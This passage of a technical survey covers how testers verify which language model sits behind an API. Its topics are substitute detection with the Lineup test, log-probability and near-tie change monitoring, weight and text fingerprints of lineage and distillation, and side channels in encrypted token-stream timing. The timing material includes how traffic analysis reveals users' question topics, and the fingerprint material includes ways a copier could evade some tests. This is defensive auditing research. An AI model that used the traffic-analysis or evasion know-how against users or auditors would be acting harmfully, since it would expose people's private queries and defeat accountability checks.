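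It also made the substitute harder to recognise. Tian trained a text classifier on ordinary conversations and set its threshold to flag about 5% of genuine replies. The table shows how often the classifier flagged the substitute's fifth reply, first when the substitute had written the whole conversation and then when it had taken over from the claimed model.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Own conversation | After taking over |
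|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | MiniMax M3 | 68% | 45% |

Training the classifier on conversations that had switched from one model to another raised detection from 72% to 83% when DeepSeek replaced Sonnet. It made no difference when MiniMax replaced Sonnet, because MiniMax wasn't in the training data.

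The substitutes had picked up the style of the earlier turns. On average, taking over a conversation raised the classifier's score for the claimed model by 6.5 logits, which multiplies the odds by nearly 700. To find out why, Tian kept the latest question the same and changed only the earlier replies. When another model paraphrased those replies, much of the effect disappeared. When a third model rewrote them in its own style, the substitute's next reply shifted towards that third model. Copying didn't explain the effect, since only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences appeared earlier in the conversation. The effect was strongest in the first turn or two after the switch but still present six turns later.

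*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) also found that identification gets harder as a conversation goes on. The chance that its classifier ranked a true match above a false one was 88% for opening passages and 77% for passages that went beyond the sixth turn. Combining several later passages raised the 77% to 82%. An investigator who has only a reply from the middle of a log should therefore be less confident than the usual accuracy figures would justify.

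Active probing avoids this problem. Tian interrupted conversations to ask for coin flips and random numbers, and the answers exposed every substitute, whether or not it had taken over from another model. But a long conversation also changes a genuine model's answers. Gemma-3-27B gave 3 as its random digit 94% of the time in a fresh conversation, but after a long one it gave 7 77% of the time.

A tester who sets the threshold on fresh conversations will therefore accuse honest sellers. With such a threshold, the random-number questions flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of long conversations and the genuine Gemma in all of them. The MMD test did worse: when its reference replies came from fresh conversations, it rejected each of the nine genuine models Tian tried in 55% to 100% of repetitions.

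An alternative that worked better is to ask for obscure facts, such as melting points, and allow for how often the genuine model contradicts its own earlier answers. Tian's simplified version flagged 3% of long conversations with the genuine model and 97% of substitutes after a switch, though on only two claimed models.

### Lineup: references with the same history

Tian's remedy, Lineup, sends the conversation so far to the official service several times and checks whether the seller's reply stands out from the official replies.

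For example, a tester might compare the seller's reply with 19 official replies. If the seller is honest, all 20 come from the same model, with the same history and settings. They are then exchangeable, meaning that each is equally likely to be the one that looks least like the claimed model. The seller's reply therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of coming last, and if it does, p = 0.05. This holds for any way of scoring the replies, so the tester doesn't need to calibrate a threshold. A poor scoring method makes the test weaker but doesn't produce more false accusations.

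Nineteen official replies per turn would be expensive, so Tian used four and combined several turns. The p-value for one turn is

u = (L + V × (T + 1)) / (m + 1)

where L is the number of official replies that look less like the claimed model than the seller's reply does, T is the number of ties, m is the number of official replies, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. A seller's reply that comes last of five gets a value between 0 and 0.2. One turn is therefore weak evidence, and at the 0.05 level it can expose a substitute at most 25% of the time.

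Fisher's method combines the turns by adding up −2 ln u. For four turns, the total has to exceed 15.5 to reject at the 0.05 level. If the seller's reply comes last every time, with u at its average of 0.1, the total is 18.4 and the overall p-value is about 0.02. If it comes last twice and second to last twice, with u at about 0.3 for the latter, the total is 14.0, which is too low to reject.

Tian fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data, then tested Lineup on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. After four turns, Lineup wrongly rejected 5.6% of conversations with the claimed model and detected 81% of those with a substitute. The detection rate ranged from 57% when MiniMax replaced Sol to 97% for two other Sol substitutes. The 16 official replies cost about 45 cents for Sonnet and 12 cents for Sol.

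Most of the benefit comes from the shared history rather than from ranking. Tian kept the same-history references but replaced the ranks with an MMD test on embeddings. This test caught every substitute after four turns and wrongly rejected 5% of honest conversations, so the MMD test's failures on long conversations came from the references.

Lineup requires access to the official service, and the official replies must be collected close in time to the seller's. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days after the seller's replies, and the test rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations. A seller that substitutes only some replies is harder to catch. When a substitute model wrote a random quarter of the replies, Lineup detected it in about 35% of conversations after eight turns, even with eight official replies per turn. Tian tested Lineup on chat, except for one small trial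 with coding agents that never ran their tools.

*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) reports that deliberate imitation has also defeated several published auditing methods. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence when the seller has a strong motive to cheat.

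## Telling checkpoints and fine-tunes apart

An endpoint that passes an audit today may run a different checkpoint next month under the same name. A tester can detect the switch without a trusted copy of the model by comparing the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. But successive checkpoints can be nearly identical, so the test has to detect much smaller differences than between an expensive model and a cheap substitute.

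Tracing a fine-tune to the model it came from requires a pattern that survives further training, unlike change detection, where the test should react to any further training.

### Tracking the log-probabilities of one token

Fine-tuning adjusts nearly all of a model's weights, so it slightly changes the probabilities behind nearly every answer, even on subjects unrelated to the new training data. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) therefore monitors an endpoint with one very cheap request. It sends the letter "x", asks for a single token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates for that token. Providers that support log-probabilities return them for 5 to 20 candidates.

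Log-probabilities vary a little between identical requests, partly because of server load, so one mismatch means nothing. The test averages repeated requests from two periods and computes

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ is the average log-probability of token i in the first period, bᵢ is its average in the second, and n is the number of tokens. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the test gives it the lowest log-probability on that list, because its true value can't be higher. The numbers below are invented.

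| Candidate token | First period | Second period, same model | Second period, changed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | −0.50 | −0.53 | −0.62 |
| X | −1.40 | −1.38 | −1.21 |
| I | −2.90 | −2.89 | −2.96 |
| S | | 0.02 | 0.12 |

A permutation test, which shuffles the requests between the two periods, then shows whether ordinary variation could explain a value of 0.12.

To measure how small a change this can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They made 58 altered copies of each of five open models of up to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 290. They made each copy by fine-tuning the model, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The fine-tuning ranged from 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step.

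The table compares log-probability tracking with the MMD test by Gao and colleagues and with a test of accuracy on 100 algebra questions. The middle column shows how often each method gave an altered copy a higher score than an unaltered one, where guessing would give 50%. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Altered copy scored higher | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 91.5% | $0.14 |
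| Algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| MMD test | 67.0% | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It could also reliably detect the deletion of one in every 1,024 weights, while the MMD test could do so only when about half the weights were deleted. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step, so the single-step result probably doesn't apply to small LoRA updates.

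Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Nobody confirmed any of these. The researchers contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details, although one of them said it makes changes regularly.

The live monitoring was also far less sensitive than the TinyChange results suggest. To avoid false alarms, the researchers flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and well outside the endpoint's usual range. An S of 1.0 means a typical candidate's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but a small fine-tune could easily have gone unnoticed.

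The method's main limitation is access. Only 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded (23%) returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes a one-token check impossible there.

### Near-tied tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) achieves similar sensitivity using only the text of the replies. It relies on finding prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.001 and lowers the other's by 0.001. The table shows made-up probabilities for the first token before and after the update.

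| Prompt | Scores before | Scores after | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 12.000 and 12.000 | 12.001 and 11.999 | 50.00% → 50.05% | 50% → 88% |
| Clear winner | 12.000 and 11.000 | 12.001 and 10.999 | 73.11% → 73.15% | 100% → 100% |

At temperature 1, detecting either change would take millions of replies. At a very low temperature, a few replies to the near-tied prompt could reveal the change, while the other prompt would still give the same answer.

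With only two candidate tokens, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one reply is

p(1 − p) × (Δ / T)²

where p is the first token's probability and Δ is the change in the gap between the two scores. In a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 0.25, so lowering the temperature makes the signal grow without limit. If one token is clearly ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero much faster than 1/T² grows, and the signal disappears.

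Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties between the top tokens, though such ties should almost never happen. They attribute the ties to rounding and to small variations between requests, which can change the token the model outputs at temperature 0. If an update widens the gap between the tokens beyond the range of these variations, the model outputs the same token every time.

To find such prompts, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The researchers used five of them, with 50 replies to each as a reference and three replies to each in later checks. If two tied answers are equally likely, three replies all agree a quarter of the time, so this would happen for all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks, (1/4)⁵, if nothing had changed. The researchers actually average how far the new answers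 are from the reference answers, which also detects partial changes.

On an extended version of TinyChange, this method gave a higher score to a model with one step of fine-tuning than to an unaltered one 87% of the time. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 a year for similar overall accuracy.

They found near-tied prompts on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and flagged eight lasting changes. One was on 29 January, when Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B, as its public changelog confirms. Two others may reflect a similar replacement of an older DeepSeek model. The remaining five may be real changes or false alarms.

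The tester has to control the temperature and see the first token the model generates. The researchers couldn't monitor two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, which comes before the answer. Models that always reason first, such as Claude Fable 5.2, would probably be difficult to monitor too.

### When outputs change but weights don't

Neither method can distinguish a new checkpoint from new hardware, new serving software or a new system prompt. This matters a lot to a regulator who needs to know whether a developer has retrained a model after its safety tests, though it may not matter to a customer whose application has stopped working.

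In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had got worse. Some suspected that Anthropic was limiting its quality or had quietly changed the models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports. Anthropic published its explanation in September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults, none of which involved new weights:

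- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A misconfiguration of servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted some replies from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.
- A compiler bug on the same type of chip affected the selection of likely tokens. It degraded Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The faults overlapped, and their symptoms varied between models and hardware. Some replies contained odd characters or broken code, while others were just worse than usual. Anthropic's checks missed the problem at first, and finding the causes took many user reports. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), one fault in Sonnet 4 lasted from 5 August to 4 September. Users were right that something had changed but wrong to think that Anthropic had changed the model.

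A method that averages requests can also miss a fault that affects only some of them. If a faulty server shifts a token's log-probability by 0.5 and receives 16% of requests, the average shifts by only 0.08. Looking at the individual readings would help, because they would fall into two clusters.

A product can also change while the model's API stays the same. In spring 2026, users again reported that Claude had become worse, this time in the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to write shorter replies. In one of Anthropic's tests, a change to that prompt lowered scores by 3%. Anthropic found that the API was unaffected, so a tester who sent "x" to it every hour would have detected no change.

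A few further checks can narrow down the cause of a change.

| Observation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The reported prompt length rises by the same number of tokens on every request | A new or longer system prompt |
| Only some requests give unusual results | A fault on some servers, or partial substitution |
| The product changes but the API doesn't | The product's prompt, settings or software |
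| An open model changes at one provider but not at others | That provider's deployment |
| The candidate tokens change but their probabilities don't | A change to the tokenizer |
| One-word answers and writing style also change, on every server | Possibly new weights |

Chauvin and colleagues saw the tokenizer pattern once, on an endpoint run by the provider Chutes. The last row is the hardest to confirm from outside, because a new system prompt can also change style and one-word answers. If the model is open, the tester can run the published checkpoint with different software and settings to see whether any of them reproduces the change. With a closed model, the tester usually needs the provider's records.

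### Lineage tests and LeaFBench

A company can download an open model, train it further and release it under a new name. Lineage tests are meant to identify the model it came from. *SoK* (2025) introduced LeaFBench, a shared benchmark for these tests, with 149 models and deployments built on seven open base models. Some have different weights because someone fine-tuned, quantized or distilled a model, or merged its weights with another model's. Others have the same weights but a different system prompt, different sampling settings or access to a document search. Testing each of the 149 against 13 possible source models gives 1,937 pairs.

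**Weights and internal representations.** A tester who has both models' weights can compare them directly. *SELF* (2025) summarises the weight matrices by their singular values and eigenvalues. Another method, HuRef, combines the matrices in ways that give the same result even if someone has reordered the network's internal units to disguise a copy.

REEF compares activations instead. The tester runs the same texts through both models and, for each model, makes a table of how similar the activations for each pair of texts are. REEF then compares the two tables with a measure called centred kernel alignment:

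CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

K and L are the two tables after centring, ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional. This works even when the two networks' layers differ in width.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, identify a model's family from the activations associated with refusals. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and average the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's internal space, which they compare with the corresponding direction in another model to see how closely the two align. Their method picked the right family out of six for all 76 fine-tuned, quantized or merged models they tried.

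This fingerprint mostly tests for shared weights, although they call it behavioural. Two models trained separately have no common internal coordinates, so their refusal directions should be unrelated even if they refuse the same requests. The test is therefore useful for proving that one model descends from another, but someone could hide a copy from it by reordering the copy's internal units, a change that wouldn't affect REEF.

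**Rare inputs.** A tester who can only question the suspect model can use prompts that nobody would normally write. *RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a string of random, very unlikely tokens and records the source model's reply. A search program then changes the prompt, token by token, to make that reply more probable. The final prompts are gibberish in a mixture of scripts. A model that gives the recorded reply to one of them probably descends from the source. The owner can publish a hash of each prompt in advance to prove that it wasn't invented after the dispute began.

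**Ordinary replies.** Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, need only text from both models. They take the openings of four programming problems and make four misspelled versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters. They collect ten replies to every version from both models, turn them into embeddings, and measure how each misspelling changes the average reply. The score is

τ = (1/K) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · (sᵢ − s̄)

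where rᵢ is the change that misspelling i causes in the source model, sᵢ is the change it causes in the suspect, r̄ and s̄ are the averages over all misspellings, and K is 16. Subtracting the averages removes effects common to every misspelling, such as generally shorter replies. What remains is high if the same misspellings affect both models in the same way. When the researchers shuffled the misspellings so that they no longer matched, the method did no better than chance.

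The table shows the share of derived models that each method caught on LeaFBench when it wrongly matched at most 1% of unrelated pairs.

| Method | What the tester compares | Derived models caught |
|---|---|---|
| *SELF* | Weights | 97.9% |
| HuRef | Weights | 88.8% |
| REEF | Activations | 63% |
| Han and colleagues | Text | 40.3% |
| *Reading Between the Lines* | Text | 36.6% |
| Gao and colleagues | Text | 32.9% |
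| Pasquini and colleagues | Text | 25.3% |

The first two figures come from a test on only 65 models. REEF scored 62.7% in that test and 63.4% in the larger one, so the two tests are probably about equally difficult. These are the best scores possible at a 1% false-match rate, with the threshold chosen after the answers were known. A tester who has to set the threshold in advance should expect somewhat lower scores.

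Even with the weaker methods, a match is fairly strong evidence of descent, but a non-match is often weak evidence against it. A SetPrint match has a likelihood ratio of about 40 in favour of descent (40.3/1), while a non-match has a ratio of about 1.7 against it (99/59.7). For SELF, the ratios are about 98 for a match and 47 for a non-match. A company accused of copying a model can't clear itself with a negative result from a text-only test.

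An owner can do better by using the source model's own weights to score the suspect's text. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how probable each token of a suspect's reply is under the source model and three unrelated open models, then trains a network to recognise the resulting patterns. On a separate set of models, with a false-match rate of 3%, the network caught between 89% and 93% of the derivatives of three reasoning models. Among ordinary chat models, it caught 100% of the derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B but only 54% of those of Llama-3.1-8B. The other methods that needed only text from the suspect mostly caught between a third and three quarters of derivatives.

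### What further training, quantization and merging do

Xu and Sheng show how different changes to a model affect one internal fingerprint, its refusal direction. A similarity of 1 means the refusal directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Change to the model | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.68 to 0.93 |
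| Merging | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Removing the model's refusals | About 0.5 |
| None (an unrelated model) | Below 0.1 |

Quantization has little effect because it rounds each weight but leaves it in place. Pruning, which deletes weights, has a much larger effect. A heavily pruned Llama model had a similarity of only about 0.3 to other models from the same base. Xu and Sheng suggest 0.2 as the threshold for a match, but they checked it against only eight unrelated models, which make 28 pairs, too few to show that the false-match rate is below 1%.

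A merged model is hard for any method to trace to a source that contributed only a small share of it. SELF and the other methods in the same comparison failed to detect that a model called dot-v2.7 contains a little of TinyLlama's weights.

For rare inputs, Tsai and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning barely touches a model's response to gibberish. They prove that, with high probability, one training update changes the log-probability of the recorded reply by at most

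ηL² [ρ + (1 − ρ) √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)]

plus a term that is negligible when the learning rate η is small. L is a limit on the size of the gradients, ρ is the share of training prompts that are similarly rare, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Fine-tuning data contains almost no gibberish, so ρ is tiny. The second part is small if ordinary examples push the reply's probability up about as often as down, which the proof assumes. Real fine-tuning also takes many updates, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

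In those experiments, an average of 93% to 100% of the prompts still worked after the researchers fine-tuned four models themselves. Results varied more across nine models that other people had built from Llama 2 7B. All ten prompts worked on a Japanese version, but only two worked on Meditron, a medical model. None worked on five unrelated models, so even two successes are some evidence that a model was built from Llama 2 7B. A provider can block such prompts by filtering out improbable text. When the researchers made the prompts look more natural, the filter rejected 20% of them instead of all, but the share that worked on a fine-tuned model fell from 100% to 80%.

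Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, also use prompts on which two tokens compete, but they avoid exact ties. They search for prompts that minimise

−log σ(m) + α|m|

where m is the first token's lead, σ(m) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and α sets the balance between the two terms. If α were 0.1, the ideal lead would be about 2.2, which makes the first token nine times as probable as the second. An exact tie can break after one training step, but a lead of that size can survive many. Another term keeps all other tokens out of contention. On 463 further-trained and 230 quantized versions of five models, the method caught most derivatives with almost no false matches. Those it missed had often lost much of their general ability.

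Fine-tuning interferes more with methods that compare only the text of ordinary replies, because it is usually meant to change those replies. System prompts and document search also affect these methods, even though they don't change the weights. LeaFBench includes all three, which probably explains much of the gap between SetPrint and the methods that use weights.

### Distillation: copied habits without copied weights

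A distilled model, or student, learns from its teacher's text, but its initial weights need not come from the teacher. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, by training Meta's Llama 3.1 on output from its own R1 model. Because the student learned its way of reasoning from R1, a style test could reasonably point to R1 while a lineage test points to Llama.

An experiment in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) shows that even a subtle habit can pass from one model to another through text alone. The teacher was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. The researchers gave it a watermark that made it favour certain tokens whenever particular experts were active. A Llama model trained on 40,000 of the teacher's passages, about 20 million tokens, picked up the watermark, even though it has no experts and received none of the teacher's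 weights.

Unplanned habits spread in the same way, which is one reason detectors attribute some new open-weight models to Claude or GPT. Distillation can therefore cause errors in any lineage test that relies on ordinary text. Yang and colleagues' method is probably vulnerable, because a student trained on the source's writing should produce text to which the source assigns high probability. LeaFBench can't measure how serious the problem is, because it counts distillation as a way to derive a model.

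The two kinds of copying should produce different patterns of evidence.

| Evidence | If the model inherited weights | If it only learned from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Usually match | Shouldn't match |
| Replies to gibberish prompts | Often match | Rarely match |
| Tokenizer | Usually matches | May differ |
| Style and ordinary answers | Often match | May match |

The row on gibberish prompts is useful when the suspect is a closed model. A distilled model normally learns from sensible prompts and replies, so it has little opportunity to learn how its teacher responds to nonsense. Tsai and colleagues list distillation among the changes that can erase their fingerprints. The test may therefore miss distilled copies, but a match is better evidence that the suspect inherited the original's weights. A model that writes like Claude but doesn't match its fingerprints could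 still be a heavily altered copy, since fine-tuning can also erase some of the matches.

Positive evidence of distillation is harder to get, because a student may have resembled the teacher before distillation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) therefore compares the student with an earlier model from the same family. Suppose a tester measures the average log-probability per token that each model gives to text by two possible teachers. The numbers are again invented.

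| Text by | Earlier model | Student | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | −1.40 | −1.10 | +0.30 |
| Teacher B | −0.95 | −0.90 | +0.05 |

The student assigns a higher probability to B's text, but so did the earlier model. The large shift towards A is better evidence about the training in between. The paper reports near-perfect accuracy at identifying the true teacher. To rule out chance similarity, the method requires a statistically significant shift and the same answer from two separate sets of prompts.

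Other methods need less information about how the student was trained. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) uses the student's weights and a list of possible teachers, but not the teachers' weights or the training data. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces individual sentences in a student's reasoning to its teacher. When the researchers tested it with the wrong teacher, the sentences it attributed to that teacher had the lowest probabilities, which suggests that the method can partly identify the right teacher.

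A tester should also run these methods on students known not to have trained on the suspected teacher's outputs. In the watermark experiment, the detector flagged students trained on unwatermarked text slightly more often than the intended 1% of the time. Even a reliable match may not identify the company whose outputs the developer collected. Many possible teachers have learned from other models, so a student of one can look like a student of another.

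## What the timing of tokens reveals

Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending tokens as the model generates them. An observer on the network can record each packet's size and arrival time, even if the text is encrypted. These measurements can help identify the model, but they also depend on the server, the network and the subject of the conversation.

### What sets the gap between tokens

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, divide the generation of a reply into two stages. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, and then it generates the tokens one at a time, taking roughly as long over each. The total time is therefore about

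F + (n − 1) × g

where F is the time to the first token, n is the number of tokens and g is the average gap between them.

Larger models usually have longer gaps between tokens, because each token takes more computation. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) measured these gaps for 16 small open models on the same graphics card. The average gap ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 9.9 for a Gemma model with 9 billion. Architecture also affects the gap. A Granite model with 3 billion parameters took 7.2 milliseconds per token, longer than the 6.2 of a Llama model more than twice its size.

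Hardware can matter more than either. On the same computer's main processor, the average gaps between tokens were 20 to 140 milliseconds. Load also matters because a server usually takes longer over each step when it handles more requests in one batch, which delays the next token for everyone in the batch.

The network then changes the timing the observer sees. A constant delay leaves the gaps between packets unchanged, but a varying delay stretches some and shrinks others. A packet can also carry several tokens. When Alhazbi and colleagues put the server in Qatar and the client in Sweden, the average gap between packets rose from 3–10 milliseconds on a local network to 57–176 milliseconds. A constant delay couldn't have caused that increase, so packets were probably carrying several tokens each.

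### Why predictable text streams faster

*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) explains speculative decoding, which many services use to speed up generation. A small, fast "draft" model predicts the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the predictions at once, which takes much less time than generating the tokens one by one. It keeps the predictions before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token.

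Suppose the draft model makes four guesses at 2 milliseconds each, and the large model takes 32 milliseconds to check them. Each round then takes 40 milliseconds and produces the accepted guesses plus one token from the large model, for a total of one to five tokens. The table shows four invented rounds for two requests.

| Round | Counting upwards: guesses accepted | Tokens sent | Random numbers: guesses accepted | Tokens sent |
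|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 3 | 7 |

After 160 milliseconds, the user has 19 tokens of the counting reply but only 7 of the random-number reply, although the same models wrote both on the same hardware. That averages about 8 milliseconds per token for counting and 23 for random numbers. The tokens from each round arrive together, so an observer sees bursts 40 milliseconds apart instead of an even stream.

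If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, a round produces an average of 1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴ tokens. That is 4.1 tokens when a is 0.9 and 1.4 when a is 0.3.

Carlini and Nasr found a similar effect in commercial models. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 ran at the same speed on easy requests, such as counting to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on the easy ones. They couldn't tell which technique OpenAI used, but speculative decoding would produce this pattern. *NetEcho* (2025) reports that DeepSeek has deployed a related method, multi-token prediction, which may produce similar bursts.

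### Identifying a model from encrypted traffic

Alhazbi and colleagues first tested whether timing differs between models even when the text is the same. They told small models to repeat an identical passage on the same machine, and the pattern of gaps between tokens still differed from model to model.

They then tried to identify ten commercial models (three from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and four from Mistral) through their public websites. They recorded about 3,000 seconds of traffic from each model. For every half-second window, they calculated 36 features from the packets' arrival times and sizes, such as the average gap between packets, the burstiness and the correlation between size and gap. A neural network (a bidirectional LSTM with an attention mechanism) took sequences of these windows, each covering about 13 seconds, and predicted the model.

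The features were necessary because, in an earlier test of the small models over the internet, a network trained on raw arrival times and sizes memorised its training data and failed on new samples.

| Where the test traffic came from | Weighted F1 score |
|---|---|
| A different day | 85% |
| Sweden, after training in Qatar | 74% |
| A VPN with a server in Germany | 71% |

The F1 score combines how often the classifier is right when it names a model with what share of that model's samples it finds. Random guessing among ten models would score about 10%. The classifier mostly confused models from the same company, so it was better at recognising the company than the exact model. Because the features include packet sizes, the scores don't measure how well timing works alone.

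In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) separate the two. They sent 60 prompts to ten open models, 100 times each, and calculated 168 features of the encrypted traffic. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and tested it on prompts it hadn't seen. With all the features and one reply per prompt, it identified the right model 95.7% of the time.

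| Type of feature | Accuracy with only this type | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet size | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Order of packets | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Rate | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Volume and direction | 30.2% | 96.3% |

A burst is an unbroken run of packets in one direction. Burst features describe each burst's size, its duration and the time until the next one. They already include some timing information, which is why removing the separate timing features did not change accuracy. A classifier using timing alone would identify the correct model two-thirds of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

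Pouryousef and colleagues also tested the classifier under conditions that differed from its training. Adding instructions before and after each prompt lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature lowered it to between 75.0% and 88.8%, depending on the setting. Increasing the number of candidate models from five to twenty had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 98.5% to 92.2%. Using reference traffic from similar requests therefore matters more than keeping the candidate list short. None of these tests included a model outside the candidate list.

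### How much of the signal belongs to the model

Pouryousef and colleagues ran all ten models on one server, so the differences in speed probably came mostly from the models. The typical gap between packets ranged from 19 milliseconds for the fastest model to 52 for the slowest. A real provider's hardware and load could easily change a model's speed by more than this difference.

The classifier could also distinguish Qwen3-14B-Base from a version of it with further training in science, recognising them 100% and 96.7% of the time, respectively. The two models have the same architecture and should run at nearly the same speed, so the classifier may be detecting differences in what they write. Longer words and different formatting change the sizes of the packets.

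But some of the signal may not come from the text. The smallest burst in a reply was almost always the same size for a given model, and the ten models had eight different sizes among them. Text varies from reply to reply, so the constant size probably comes from something the server adds. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest it could come from metadata or from the way the server ends a stream. For example, a server that included the model's name in each message would send slightly more data for a model with a longer name.

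This matters because burst sizes held most of the identifying information. Choosing one model from ten takes 3.3 bits, and Pouryousef and colleagues estimate that burst sizes supplied 3.0 bits and the gaps 1.7. If much of the burst-size information comes from the message format, the classifier could fail when another provider serves the same model. Pouryousef and colleagues describe the result as a fingerprint of the deployed system.

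| What the observer measures | What the model contributes | What the serving system contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | Size and architecture | Hardware, load and quantization |
| Bursts | How predictable its text is | The draft model, the number of guesses and the grouping of tokens |
| Packet size | Tokenizer, wording and formatting | Message format and padding |
| Total time | Length of the reply | Speed and any limit on length |

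Timing patterns can also change without notice. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers to tell which of two prompts a user had sent, then kept testing them for a month. Their accuracy held steady on Claude 3 and declined slowly on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5 it suddenly dropped to chance, which suggests that OpenAI had changed how it served that model. The classifiers identified prompts, but a model fingerprint based on the same gaps between tokens would probably fail in the same way.

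Timing is most useful for a narrower question, such as whether a service that claims to have its own model is really forwarding requests to a known provider. Alhazbi and colleagues had this case in mind. The service can block questions about the model's identity, but unless it changes the stream, the original provider's timing remains detectable. A tester can compare it with traffic collected from that provider on the same day with the same prompts. Alhazbi and colleagues assume that the service wouldn't add random delays, because customers would notice the worse performance, but a determined cheat might add them anyway.

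### The same traffic reveals the conversation

The kind of request also affects the traffic. In a separate test, Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier for each model to recognise six kinds of request, including coding, mathematics and summarising. The classifiers used only the encrypted replies and were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Timing was the most useful type of feature in this test and gave 55.4% accuracy on its own.

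This makes it easy to attribute traffic to the wrong model. For example, an investigator who compares traffic from a coding session with a reference from casual chat may mistake a difference between tasks for a difference between models.

Token timing can also expose what users ask about. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone watching a network could pick out questions about the legality of money laundering. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of the question, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated ones. They scored classifiers on detecting the money laundering questions, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100% is perfect and guessing scores about 50%. For a typical model, the score was about 97% using packet sizes alone and 71% using timing alone.

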